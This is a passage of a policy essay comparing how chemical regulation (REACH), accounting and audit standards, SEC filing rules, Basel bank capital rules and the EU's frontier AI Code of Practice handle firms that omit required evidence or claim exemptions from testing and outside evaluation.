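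Both studies covered eight topics, including reproductive harm, genetic damage, breakdown in the environment and toxicity to wildlife. The researchers first checked whether the dossiers contained the standard tests. They then compared many of the omissions and substitutes with the formal conditions in REACH, and examined some of the harder arguments in more detail.

| | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
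|---|---|---|
| Dossiers submitted by | March 2014 | March 2017 |
| Dossiers screened | 1,814 | 2,053 |
| Dossiers given a closer look | Those with omissions or substitutes left unresolved by the screening, with some exclusions | A random sample of 500, where they contained omissions or substitutes |
| Entries that complied | 19–56%, depending on the topic | 14–57%, average 45% |
| Entries that did not comply | 12–61% | 9–46%, average 24% |
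| Entries left unresolved | 12–61% | 11–76%, average 31% |

An entry here means everything one dossier contains on one topic. In the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, 12% of entries rested on an accepted standard test of the chemical itself, while 57% relied on an exemption, either an omission or a substitute.

The 24% figure includes entries where the firm provided neither a suitable study nor an adequate reason for leaving it out, so it is not the rate of false exemption claims. The researchers judged only 8% of entries non-compliant at the screening stage, but the rate reached 24% in the sample after they checked the omissions and substitutes. This suggests that many of the failures involved arguments that looked acceptable until someone read them.

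Failure was most common for toxicity to wildlife, at 46% of entries, so at least 46% of the sampled dossiers failed on one or more topics. Reproductive harm had the lowest failure rate, at 9%, but the researchers could not reach a conclusion on 76% of those entries.

The quality of the arguments also varied by type. In the later study, 61% of read-across claims met the formal conditions and 17% did not. Of the weight-of-evidence claims, 28% met the conditions, 24% did not, and almost half remained unresolved. An argument that combines several imperfect sources is harder to check, so a firm with a weak case may benefit from making its argument more complicated.

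"Complied" mostly means that an entry met the formal conditions. The researchers generally did not assess whether the science was sound, and Oertel, Maul and colleagues warn that their method is not comparable with ECHA's official checks. Some entries that passed might fail a closer scientific review, and some unresolved entries might pass. The dossiers are also old, and firms may have updated them since. The studies are good evidence that weak exemptions were widespread in the 2010s, but they do not give a current failure rate.

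### How much ECHA checks

The National Law Review reports that ECHA carried out 313 compliance checks in 2024 and sent firms 208 decisions. These figures cannot be used to calculate the share of all dossiers that fail, because decisions in a given year can come from checks that began in an earlier one, as SNF's did, and because ECHA chooses dossiers that it suspects have gaps.

Older headline figures have the same problem. Citeline's *ECHA Report* lists 183 new checks in 2016 and 168 requests for more data, and describes about 91% of the evaluated dossiers as lacking crucial information. ECHA was looking for bad dossiers, so the high percentage shows that its method of finding them worked well. The German random sample is a better guide to dossiers in general, although the researchers applied different criteria.

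Between 2009 and 2024, ECHA checked 23% of registrations. The share was 34% for chemicals registered at 100 tonnes or more. JD Supra reports that the legal target rose from 5% to 20% in 2019. One check can cover many firms that share data on the same chemical, so the 313 checks in 2024 covered almost 2,000 registrations. But most registrations have never had a compliance check, and a firm with a weak claim can reasonably hope that it won't be checked soon.

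When ECHA checks, it tends to ask for a lot more information. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* counts 1,198 decisions over five years requiring 6,693 further pieces of information, an average of between five and six per decision.

According to the National Law Review report on 2024, companies had provided the requested information in about 70% of the cases where ECHA completed its follow-up. ECHA referred the other 30% to national authorities for enforcement. The companies in those cases may have sold a chemical for years while relying on an exemption that ECHA rejected.

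### Sparing animals

The best argument for generous exemptions is that many standard tests kill animals. REACH allows testing on vertebrates only as a last resort, and this rule binds ECHA as well as firms. Annex XI requires a firm to omit further vertebrate tests for a dangerous property when the weight of evidence is sufficient to show whether the chemical has that property. A regulator that rejected every imperfect substitute for these tests could therefore make animals suffer for very little new knowledge.

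However, animal welfare does not override the evidence requirement. Fasey and Bolzonello describe two appeals about chemicals used only in cosmetics, in which the firm argued that the EU's cosmetics law banned the animal tests that ECHA wanted. The Board answered that the cosmetics law protects people who use the finished product, while REACH also protects the workers who make it. The firm might have qualified for the exposure exemption if consumers had been the only people exposed to the chemicals, but workers could be exposed too.

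Firms also complain that ECHA applies the rules too rigidly. SNF argued that ECHA had no right to insist on every detail of the standard 90-day study. SNF also said national authorities already relied on the German document, which contained a stricter safe level than the studies cited by the other firms.

This argument deserves some weight, because a stricter limit may protect people better than a more complete dossier would. But a safe level accounts only for the effects that researchers looked for. ECHA had found that the evidence did not adequately cover animals' responses to stimuli or damage to their sexual organs, so those kinds of harm might still occur below the stricter limit.

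### The Commission's ideas for Annex XI

In April 2025 the European Commission presented national authorities with possible amendments to Annex XI. Three campaign groups, HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust, responded the following month in *Comments on the proposed amendments for REACH Annex XI* (2025), which also summarises the amendments.

Some of the ideas would have made claims easier to check. A firm would have had to justify a claim that testing was technically impossible. The Commission also wanted to specify what counts as adequate documentation and how a firm must show that two chemicals are similar enough for read-across. The campaign groups supported the duty to justify claims of impossibility and the clearer rules on read-across.

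The groups objected to changes that would have given more weight to substitutes for standard tests. The Commission wanted to make clear that an adaptation could show that a hazard was absent as well as present. It would also have removed the rule that a firm must use the standard test to confirm a laboratory result that found no hazard, and the condition that evidence from adaptations be adequate for classification or risk assessment. The groups argued that a laboratory test can miss a danger, for example because cells in a dish do not process a chemical as a body does, or because an organism is vulnerable only at certain stages of its development.

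Authorities can currently classify a chemical as hazardous from laboratory tests alone only for a few specific hazards. The groups called this inconsistent, arguing that if the same kind of test could clear a chemical, it should also be enough to classify one as hazardous. It is fair to expect a firm that wants to rely on good results from any substitute to accept bad ones too.

The Commission also had a reasonable aim, since an animal test adds nothing where a laboratory method predicts harm just as reliably. The annex already waives confirmation for validated methods, so the practical question is how much proof of reliability a new method needs. The Commission would have referred to criteria from the OECD, the intergovernmental body that publishes standard test methods.

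Its draft did not change the exposure ground. The campaign groups thought this ground often worked badly, because dossiers tend to contain poor information about how people use a chemical and who is exposed to it.

### Where the REACH revision stands

These ideas were part of preparations for a wider revision of REACH, which the Commission has since abandoned for its current term. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the proposal would not go ahead, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that firms needed legal certainty.

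The Commission plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes through secondary legislation, which it prepares with committees of national officials. Annex XI, which contains grounds for omitting a test, is one of those annexes, so those grounds could change without a full legislative debate or any change to the regulation's main text.

SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the German chemical industry association, VCI, welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy. Campaigners had already complained about industry's influence on the revision. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum.

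The Commission has also promised stronger enforcement. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers, describes a recent project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 checks in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the registration it needed. Their suppliers had not submitted a registration dossier, so they did not need to claim an exemption from any test.

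## Finance: "impracticable" accounts and extra capital for missing data

Unlike REACH, accounting standards state explicitly when cost is and isn't an excuse for missing information. International bank capital rules let a bank go without market data if it holds more capital against losses. The accounting standards are meant to inform investors and the capital rules to keep banks solvent, rather than to show that a product is safe, but here too the firm knows much more than the reviewer about why the evidence is missing.

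### Recalculating old accounts

When a company changes an accounting policy, such as how it values its inventory, readers can no longer compare this year's accounts with last year's, so the company must usually recalculate the earlier figures as if it had always followed the new policy. It must also correct any material error it finds in old accounts.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the standards that companies follow in many countries outside the United States. IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, known as IAS 8, excuses a company from recalculating only to the extent that doing so is "impracticable". This means that the company "cannot apply it after making every reasonable effort to do so". For an earlier year, at least one of three things must be true:

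- The company can't determine the effects of the change or correction.
- It would have to make assumptions about what its managers intended at the time.
- It would have to make significant estimates, and can't objectively separate what it could have known then from what came to light later.

The last condition is meant to keep hindsight out of the accounts. In the IASB's example, a company correcting an old estimate of what it owed employees for sick leave must ignore the unusually severe flu season that followed. A company can exclude hindsight if it knows which information it had at the time, but this may not be possible when it is estimating the past value of an asset that nobody was trading, because a valuer working today can't easily disregard what has happened since.

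Needing to estimate does not make a requirement "impracticable", because companies estimate all the time. A staff paper for the IASB (2017) calls the test "a high threshold". It comes close to requiring impossibility, since no amount of money will recover a record that nobody kept. The word "reasonable" in the test still leaves some room for cost, because a company could in principle employ people for years to reconstruct old transactions.

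Under IAS 8, a company can qualify for an exemption because it did not collect the necessary data, whether or not it should have. Under REACH, by contrast, the obstacle must come from the properties of the chemical. IAS 8's leniency is fair when a new accounting rule requires figures that a company had no reason to keep. It is less fair when the company is correcting an error, since bad record-keeping could have caused both the error and the inability to correct it.

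The exemption covers only the periods for which data are missing. A company that lacks data for 2023 but has them for 2024 must apply the change from 2024. It must also disclose why the full recalculation was impracticable, and how and from when it applied the change.

### When a required figure would mislead

IAS 8 has a separate rule for inappropriate requirements. In "extremely rare circumstances", a company may conclude that following a requirement would be so misleading that it would defeat the purpose of the accounts. It can then depart from the requirement, unless the law it reports under prohibits this.

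The company must name the requirement, explain why following it would mislead, and describe what it did instead. It must also disclose how the departure changed each item in the accounts. This requires calculating the figure it considers misleading, so it can't use this ground to avoid the calculation. If others in similar circumstances comply, there is a rebuttable presumption against the company. Notified bodies use similar reasoning when they look for clinical data on competing devices.

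Making a firm produce the evidence it calls uninformative makes no sense for a clinical trial, because by the time the evidence existed, patients would already have taken part and the firm would have spent the money. It makes more sense when the firm can produce the evidence easily, for example by a calculation from its own books.

### Cost as an open reason

The IASB has twice considered letting companies avoid recalculation because of its cost. Its *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 8* (2022) records that a 2002 draft would have exempted them where the work involved "undue cost or effort". The board dropped this exemption after consultation. It decided that managers' views of undue cost were too subjective for different companies to apply the test consistently, and that weighing costs against benefits was its own job when writing the rules.

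The second attempt covered only changes that follow from an agenda decision, in which the IASB's interpretations committee explains how an existing standard applies. IAS Plus' *IAS 8 — Changes in accounting policies* reports that some committee members asked how a company could document that the costs exceeded the benefits. A company can show what it would pay its accountants, but it may have little idea how much a better figure is worth to the people who read its accounts. The IASB (2020) dropped the plan after respondents warned that the test would be costly to apply and difficult to enforce and audit. By then it also saw less need for the change.

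The board does allow for cost when it writes a new standard, and often exempts every company from some recalculation. REACH similarly requires fewer tests at lower tonnages. IAS 8 contains one small exception, which lets companies plead undue cost or effort over 2018 amendments that updated references to the board's general principles.

Smaller companies have more freedom. The IASB's *IFRS for SMEs Accounting Standard* (2025) is for companies that have no publicly traded shares or debt and don't hold money for a broad group of outsiders, as banks and insurers do. It exempts them from some requirements if complying would involve undue cost or effort. For example, a company that grows crops must account separately for the plants that bear them only if it can measure those plants without undue cost or effort.

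| | "Impracticable" in IAS 8 | "Undue cost or effort" for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | It cannot comply after every reasonable effort | The extra cost or effort substantially exceeds the benefit to readers of the accounts |
| Main use | Recalculating figures for earlier years | Any requirement that expressly offers the exemption |
| What it must disclose | The circumstances, and how and from when it applied the change | That it used the exemption, and why compliance would involve undue cost or effort |

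To use the exemption, managers must consider how the missing information could affect readers' decisions. If the exemption applies again later, they must make a new judgement using the information they have then. A company that declined to pay a valuer one year can't automatically make the same decision later if valuations have become cheaper or more important.

The company can therefore admit that a valuation would be useful but argue that the fee is too high, which the maker of the wound rinse couldn't do. The weakness is that managers judge both the cost and the benefit, and the duty to give reasons doesn't expressly require them to publish figures for either.

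The IASB justifies a lower threshold by saying that these companies aren't accountable to public stakeholders. A bank considering a loan to a small company can also ask for the missing valuation and refuse to lend without it. Workers who breathe in a chemical don't have that bargaining power, so the accounting exemption is a weaker precedent for safety evidence than it first appears.

### An auditor without enough evidence

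Most large companies must have an independent auditor check their accounts. The auditor's ordinary opinion gives readers reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one big enough to affect readers' decisions. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has no basis for that assurance and must change the opinion, even if there is a good reason for the gap.

*ISA 705 Revised*, an international standard in the copy published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, lists three kinds of modified opinion. The auditor chooses among them based on whether the accounts are wrong or only might be wrong, and whether the effects are pervasive.

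| | Material but limited effects | Material and pervasive effects |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence to know | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) defines pervasive effects as those that are not confined to specific items, that could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or that concern disclosures fundamental to understanding them. An auditor who can't inspect the stock in one foreign warehouse would normally qualify the opinion, approving the accounts except for the possible effects on stock. If the company had lost most of its sales records, the auditor would disclaim, giving no opinion on the accounts.

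The choice doesn't depend on why the evidence is missing. An auditor can be equally unable to vouch for the sales figures whether a fire destroyed the records or a manager won't release them. The auditor may care a good deal about the manager's motives, but readers learn about the missing evidence in either case.

An auditor who issues a disclaimer because records are missing states that they don't know whether the accounts are right. This isn't quite an adverse default, because the auditor doesn't conclude that the accounts are wrong, as they would in an adverse opinion. Lenders and shareholders can draw their own conclusions, and since they may assume the worst, the company has a reason to find the records. A medicines regulator can't leave the conclusion to the public, because it has to decide whether the drug goes on sale.

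### Late reports and incomplete reasons

Companies with shares on American stock exchanges must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that will miss a deadline has to file Form 12b-25, also called Form NT, and explain why. To get extra time, it must state that it could not remove the cause of the delay without "unreasonable effort or expense". It then has up to 15 more calendar days for an annual report and five for a quarterly one.

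This is a short deferral because of difficulty, and the SEC doesn't approve it in advance. The company must also disclose any significant change it expects in its results from the same period a year earlier. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Eight Companies and Signals Need for Better Disclosures* (2021), a law firm memo, calls the notice "a decision point for making potentially sensitive disclosure to the market". The company may have to choose between giving a vague reason and warning investors that its earlier accounts were wrong.

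In April 2021 the SEC charged eight companies with giving incomplete reasons when they asked for more time (SEC, 2021). None had disclosed that it expected to restate or correct its earlier accounts, and each announced that it would do so within 4 to 14 days of asking. The SEC also found that they had not disclosed an expected significant change in quarterly income or revenue. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

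Five of the companies agreed to pay $25,000 and three agreed to pay $50,000, for a total of $275,000. Of the three that paid more, one had filed two deficient notices, one had also filed another kind of report late, and one had also missed the extended deadline. *Recent SEC Enforcement Activity Serves as a Reminder* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes further cases in which five companies agreed to pay between $35,000 and $60,000.

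The SEC found the 2021 cases by using data analytics to look for companies that filed notice that a report would be late and then quickly announced a restatement. It could compare each company's explanation with what the company told investors a few days later, so it did not need to decide how much effort would have been unreasonable.

This check is easy, but it works only when the truth soon comes out. If a company blames a staff shortage for its delay and has no restatement to announce, the SEC has nothing to compare with that explanation. A chemical company that wrongly omits a toxicity study may never publish anything that contradicts its reasons. The penalties were also small. For some companies, delaying bad news to investors by another week or two could be worth more than $25,000, although being named in an SEC press release also does damage.

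### Which prices count as evidence

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can lose money when market prices move. Regulators therefore require it to fund part of its business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from around the world, sets minimum standards that each country writes into its own rules. Its standards for trading losses come from the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB).

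A bank can use formulas set by regulators, known as the standardised approach, to calculate the capital it needs for trading. If its supervisor approves, it can use its own model for some trading desks instead. The model estimates expected shortfall in a period of market stress, meaning the average of the worst 2.5% of losses.

The model includes many risk factors, which are market rates and prices that affect the value of the bank's holdings. Examples include the dollar-yen exchange rate and the extra interest a particular company pays to borrow. The model can estimate how far a factor might move only if past prices are available.

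The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* therefore allows a factor into the expected-shortfall model only if the bank can find enough real prices for it. A real price can come from the bank's own trade, from a verifiable trade between two independent parties, or from a committed quote, at which the party making the quote must buy or sell. The bank's internal valuations don't count. It can count only one price a day, and must meet one of two conditions:

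- It has at least 24 real prices over a year, and no 90-day period in the last 12 months has fewer than four.
- It has at least 100 real prices over the last 12 months.

A bond that trades once a fortnight passes the test, with about 26 prices spread through the year. A bond that trades daily for six weeks after it is issued and then stops fails, because it soon has a 90-day period with too few prices. The second condition has no rule about gaps, so a bond that traded every working day for five months could pass after seven months without a trade. Even if a factor passes, supervisors can still exclude it from the model if the data used to calibrate the model are unsuitable.

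Banks can group similar prices to reach the required number. For a company's borrowing costs, for example, a bank can pool prices from bonds with 3.5 to 7.5 years left to run. Broad groups make it easier to find enough prices, but narrow ones help the model match the bank's actual gains and losses. The committee expects banks to consider that trade-off when they design their models.

A bank could also try to manufacture evidence by publishing its own quotes, which count if an outside vendor, trading platform or exchange collects and verifies them. False quotes would be expensive, though, because the bank must trade at the quoted price if someone accepts, and each quote must be for a non-negligible amount and reflect normal market conditions.

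### The charge for a factor that fails

A risk factor with too few real prices counts as non-modellable under the rules, so the bank leaves it out of the expected-shortfall model and calculates a separate stress loss for it. According to the capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the stress must be at least as severe as the one used for the modelled factors and must cover at least 20 days of market movements, whereas the model uses 10 days for the most heavily traded factors. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss, which for a bond it owns would be the bond's full value.

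The bank combines the stress losses with this formula:

Charge = √(Σ Cᵢ²) + √(Σ Eⱼ²) + √((ρ × Σ Sₖ)² + (1 − ρ²) × Σ Sₖ²)

Each C is a stress loss from one borrower's credit risk, and each E is a loss from one company's shares. The formula treats the losses within each of these groups as unrelated, but a bank can use this treatment only if it gives its supervisor an analysis showing that it is justified. Each S is the loss from one of the remaining factors. The parameter ρ, which allows for some of those losses happening together, is 0.6.

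Suppose a bank has two factors in the remaining group, each with a stress loss of $10 million. In millions, the losses add up to 20 and their squares add up to 200. The capital for these two factors is therefore √((0.6 × 20)² + 0.64 × 200) = √(144 + 128) = √272, or about $16.5 million. The bank needs this capital on top of the amount from its model.

The charge would be $20 million if both losses were certain to happen together and about $14.1 million if they were unrelated. Multiplied out, the formula gives each pair of losses a correlation of 0.36, the square of 0.6.

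The reduction for spreading risk grows with the number of factors, but the charge for this group can't fall below 60% of the total stress losses, however many factors lack data. For example, ten factors with losses of $10 million each produce a charge of about $65 million, compared with $32 million if the losses were unrelated and $100 million if they all occurred together.

### Why the supervisor can ignore the excuse

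A bank may lack prices for a bond because hardly anyone trades it, because a data vendor charges too much, or because the bank never looked. The capital charge is the same in each case, so the supervisor doesn't have to decide whether the prices were impossible to get or just hard to get, and the bank gains nothing by misstating the reason.

The bank also has to compare the cost of the evidence with its value, which regulators elsewhere find hard to do from outside. If price data for a risk factor costs $100,000 a year and would save the bank $500,000 a year in capital costs, the bank has a good reason to buy it. If the saving would be only $20,000, the bank can accept the capital charge, and creditors still have some protection.

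A supervisor still has to judge whether the prices represent the risk factor and whether the stress scenario is severe enough. Both judgements are about the possible loss, which the supervisor needs to understand anyway. The rule requiring the maximum loss discourages a bank from submitting weak scenarios in the hope that the supervisor will eventually give in.

The rules also include a more conventional exemption, which lets a bank leave a factor out of its calculations if it satisfies its supervisor that the omission is justified. A bank could use this to avoid the charge by describing a factor with few prices as unimportant. A separate check, the profit and loss attribution test, discourages this by comparing the gains and losses implied by the risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems. If the model omits an important factor, the two will tend to match poorly, and the desk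 may lose permission to use the model.

The approach requires a sensible way to put an amount of money on missing evidence. Capital works because a trading loss is an amount of money, and a bank can set money aside to cover it. It is harder to say how much a firm should set aside for an unknown effect on unborn children. Other industries can still make an adverse assumption by default, as some AI developers do when they treat a dangerous capability as present because they cannot rule it out.

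If trading nearly stops across many banks, for example in a financial crisis, supervisors may let a factor stay in the model although it fails the price test. The Basel Committee limits this exception to the most extraordinary circumstances and warns that it should not help to lower capital requirements. The exception allows for the fact that no bank can create a market by itself. Every supervisor can see such an event, so an individual bank's excuse hardly matters.

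### Objections from banks and the 2019 changes

While the committee was developing the price test, banks objected that collecting prices and matching them to thousands of risk factors would be expensive, and that the charge would penalise ordinary business in markets where trading is rare or seasonal. For example, investors may trade a company's bonds heavily just after issue and then keep them for years, and a bank that deals in those bonds can do little to produce more prices.

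Cost is the weaker objection, because the rules let banks use prices from outside vendors if auditors check the vendors' data. Several banks can then share the expense, much as chemical companies share animal studies under REACH.

Rare trading is a more serious problem, but the charge still has some justification. If few people trade a bond, the bank may be wrong about its value and may struggle to sell it in a crisis, even when nobody is to blame for the lack of data. The charge may not match the size of these risks, since the same correlation parameter applies to very different factors. If it is too high, banks may stop dealing in the bonds of smaller companies, making it harder for those companies to borrow.

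The committee eased the rule in January 2019, in a revised standard published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The 2016 version required 24 real prices a year with no more than a month between prices, so a lull in summer trading could disqualify a factor. The revision replaced the one-month limit with the limit on 90-day periods and added the option of qualifying with 100 prices a year.

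It also changed the formula. Under the 2016 version, a bank added up most of the stress losses, so the two factors in the example above would have required $20 million instead of $16.5 million. That version already treated unrelated losses more generously when they came from the credit of particular borrowers, and the revision extended this treatment to the shares of particular companies. These changes made the charge smaller and the test easier to pass, but the consequence of failing still did not depend on the bank's reason for failing.

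### Where the rules stand

The EU's full market-risk rules were due to apply from January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission postponed them for three years, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). A temporary regime would run from 2027 to the end of 2029 unless EU governments or the European Parliament vetoed it within six months. The Commission did not want European banks to be at a disadvantage while it waited to see what Britain and the United States would do.

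Concern about competition is a political reason for delay and isn't evidence that the charge for missing prices is too high. But it shows a weakness of adverse defaults that are expensive for firms. A bank that can't argue its way out of the charge has a strong reason to lobby against the rule, and a government may listen if foreign banks face an easier one.

In July 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed introducing the standardised approach in January 2027 and delaying the new internal-model rules until January 2028. American regulators had proposed their version in July 2023, but banks strongly opposed it. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, September 2026) described the US rules as softer. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new framework, had chosen the standardised approach but believed their regulators could still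 follow the American example.

The charge for missing prices applies only to desks that use an internal model, so a bank that finds the evidence too troublesome can avoid the price test by using the regulators' formulas. This needn't make the bank less safe if the formulas are cautious enough, but it removes a reason to collect data. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks to use their own models.

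The Commission also plans permanent changes and intended to start work on them later in 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). The European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, may make recommendations before the end of the year. Participants at a workshop in mid-October discussed changes to the profit and loss attribution test and to the charge for borrowers' defaults (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*). Weakening the attribution test could also affect how banks handle missing data, because the test makes it harder for a bank to leave an awkward risk factor out of its model.

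## The EU code for frontier AI: when outside evaluation may be omitted

Under the Basel rules, a formula sets the capital a bank must hold when it lacks price data. The EU's code for advanced AI also makes developers account for a missing outside evaluation, but lets them decide how much its absence matters. In an outside evaluation, people independent of the developer use structured tests to examine what an AI model can do or tends to do.

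### What the Code is and who has signed it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that such models could cause. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) describes in detail how to do this.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, however. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show compliance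 another way.

The safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks. They must always consider four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

### What Appendix 3.5 requires

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own evaluations. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. If they need access to commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. A notified body that relies on manufacturers' fees might struggle to meet this requirement.

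The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Access can include a version of the model with the fewest safety measures, because a model's refusals can hide what it can do.

A developer may omit the outside evaluation of a particular risk on either of two grounds:

- Similarity: the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.
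- A failed search: the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

The similarity exemption works like read-across for chemicals. The developer predicts the risk of a new model from what it knows about an old one, so another outside evaluation should add little. The failed-search exemption covers evidence that would be informative but that the developer failed to get. The developer might still have found an evaluator by searching longer or paying more.

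To use the failed-search exemption, a developer must have made "early search efforts" and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code doesn't define "early", but its example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, or about four weeks. The evaluation takes another four weeks, and negotiating a contract adds more time, so the search would reasonably have to start more than eight weeks before launch.

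The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. It already has to include a safety margin in that judgement, and the margin should be wider when an outside evaluation is missing, but the Code doesn't specify by how much. A developer could conclude that the uncertainty is small and release the model as planned, so this adverse default is much weaker than a bank's capital charge.

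| | Similarity | Failed search |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The model poses no materially greater risk than a safe reference model | It searched early, promptly notified the evaluators it identified and still could not appoint one |
| Evidence that remains | The developer's own evaluations and a comparison with the reference model | The developer's own evaluations |
| Effect on the judgement of risk | A safety margin in the comparison | The developer must allow for the added uncertainty |
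| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk | Still required |
| Explanation to the regulator | Required | Required |
| When the exemption ends | Within six months of the reference model losing its status, unless the developer finds another | No date set |

Developers must still open the model to outside evaluators after release, so a failed search for evaluators partly postpones the outside evaluation. Evaluators who were too busy in March can test the model in June. By then the public has been using it for months, but they may still discover a danger that the developer missed.

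### Comparing a model with a safe reference

Appendix 2 sets three conditions for a reference model:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and its report has reached the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safety measures. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. A competitor's model qualifies in the same way only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
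- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model released in June 2025 can therefore serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. This does little for developers of the most capable models, which now score far above anything on sale then, but it is more useful to a company releasing a smaller, cheaper model.

The new model must then pass three tests of its own:

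- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On relevant benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, its scores are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within "a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks can be lightweight but must be state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
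- There are no known differences between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

The developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge, so greater uncertainty should make it harder to qualify for the exemption.

These tests are much easier for a reviewer to apply than the phrase "not deemed appropriate" in the EU device regulation, because anyone with the file can compare two lists of scores. Their weakest word is "known", which gives a developer an incentive to examine its new model less closely, since it will then know of fewer differences. Wagner described the same incentive for makers of toxic chemicals. Lightweight benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal an ability that nobody expected. The Code partly compensates by requiring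 open-ended testing in the developer's own evaluations.

Small increases could also add up to a serious one if each model could serve as the reference for the next. The Code doesn't expressly forbid such a chain, but its wording suggests that it isn't allowed. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 treats whatever a similar model skips as part of that assessment. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that a model that has used the exemption can't be a reference.

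A reference model can lose its status, for example after an incident that reveals an unexpected danger. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the similar model that relied on it, or to complete everything it skipped. This deadline is much shorter than the 36 months drug companies get when the EMA revokes a paediatric waiver. But here the new information is bad news about the reference model, and the similar model can normally stay on sale in the meantime. The developer must act sooner if it has reason to think the similar model's own risks are no longer acceptable.

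Similar models are exempt from other duties too. Their developers don't need to publish a summary of the safety report. If the model is similar for every risk, they also don't need to update the report every six months. So when a developer wrongly classes a model as similar, many of the people who might have noticed the mistake lose the chance to do so.

### What "appropriate" means in the Code

Unlike the device regulation, the Code defines "appropriate". The term means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk (Samwald et al.). A measure can meet this definition by following best practice, matching the state of the art or going beyond it. The definition does not mention cost, time or convenience.

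This makes it hard to argue, as the maker of the wound rinse did, that an informative test is inappropriate because it would use too many resources. A developer could still argue that an expensive evaluation isn't "necessary", but it would have to show that a cheaper one serves the purpose equally well. The Code's preamble likewise says that developers will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule the risk out. It also requires effort in proportion to the risk and says that the work deserves "significant investment of time and resources".

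Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but they have no separate exemption from it.

The two exemptions in Appendix 3.5 depend on the terms "early", "adequately qualified", "negligible" and "minor", not on "appropriate". The glossary defines none of these four terms, although Appendix 3.5 lists what adequate qualification involves. The definition of "appropriate" matters more for the surrounding provisions, such as how much access an evaluator should get.

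### When evaluators refuse the terms

Suppose a developer opens a public call for outside evaluators three months before launching a model. Two qualified groups apply to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer offers them access only to the version the public will use, with all safety filters on. Both groups decline because the filters would block most of what they want to measure, and the developer reports that it failed to appoint an evaluator.

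The better reading of the exemption is that a developer can't rely on a refusal that it caused by offering less than the Code requires. Appendix 3.5 obliges the developer to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and filtered access would not achieve the purpose of this evaluation. On a literal reading, the exemption might still apply, because the developer searched early, replied promptly and appointed nobody, and the exemption doesn't expressly require it to have offered reasonable terms. But the Code calls for its provisions to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which supports the first reading.

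If the groups had refused to protect the trade secrets they needed to see, they would not have been adequately qualified, and the developer could have turned them down and still used the exemption.

Many disputes would fall between these two examples. The Code sets no fee for evaluators. It limits how long a developer can delay the publication of outside findings, normally to 30 business days, but that limit applies to testing after release. A developer could offer a low fee or demand a veto over publication, and then describe the evaluators' refusal as a shortage of evaluators. The developer must justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't explicitly require the justification to include the terms it offered. The AI Office would have to ask for those terms or hear about them from the evaluators.

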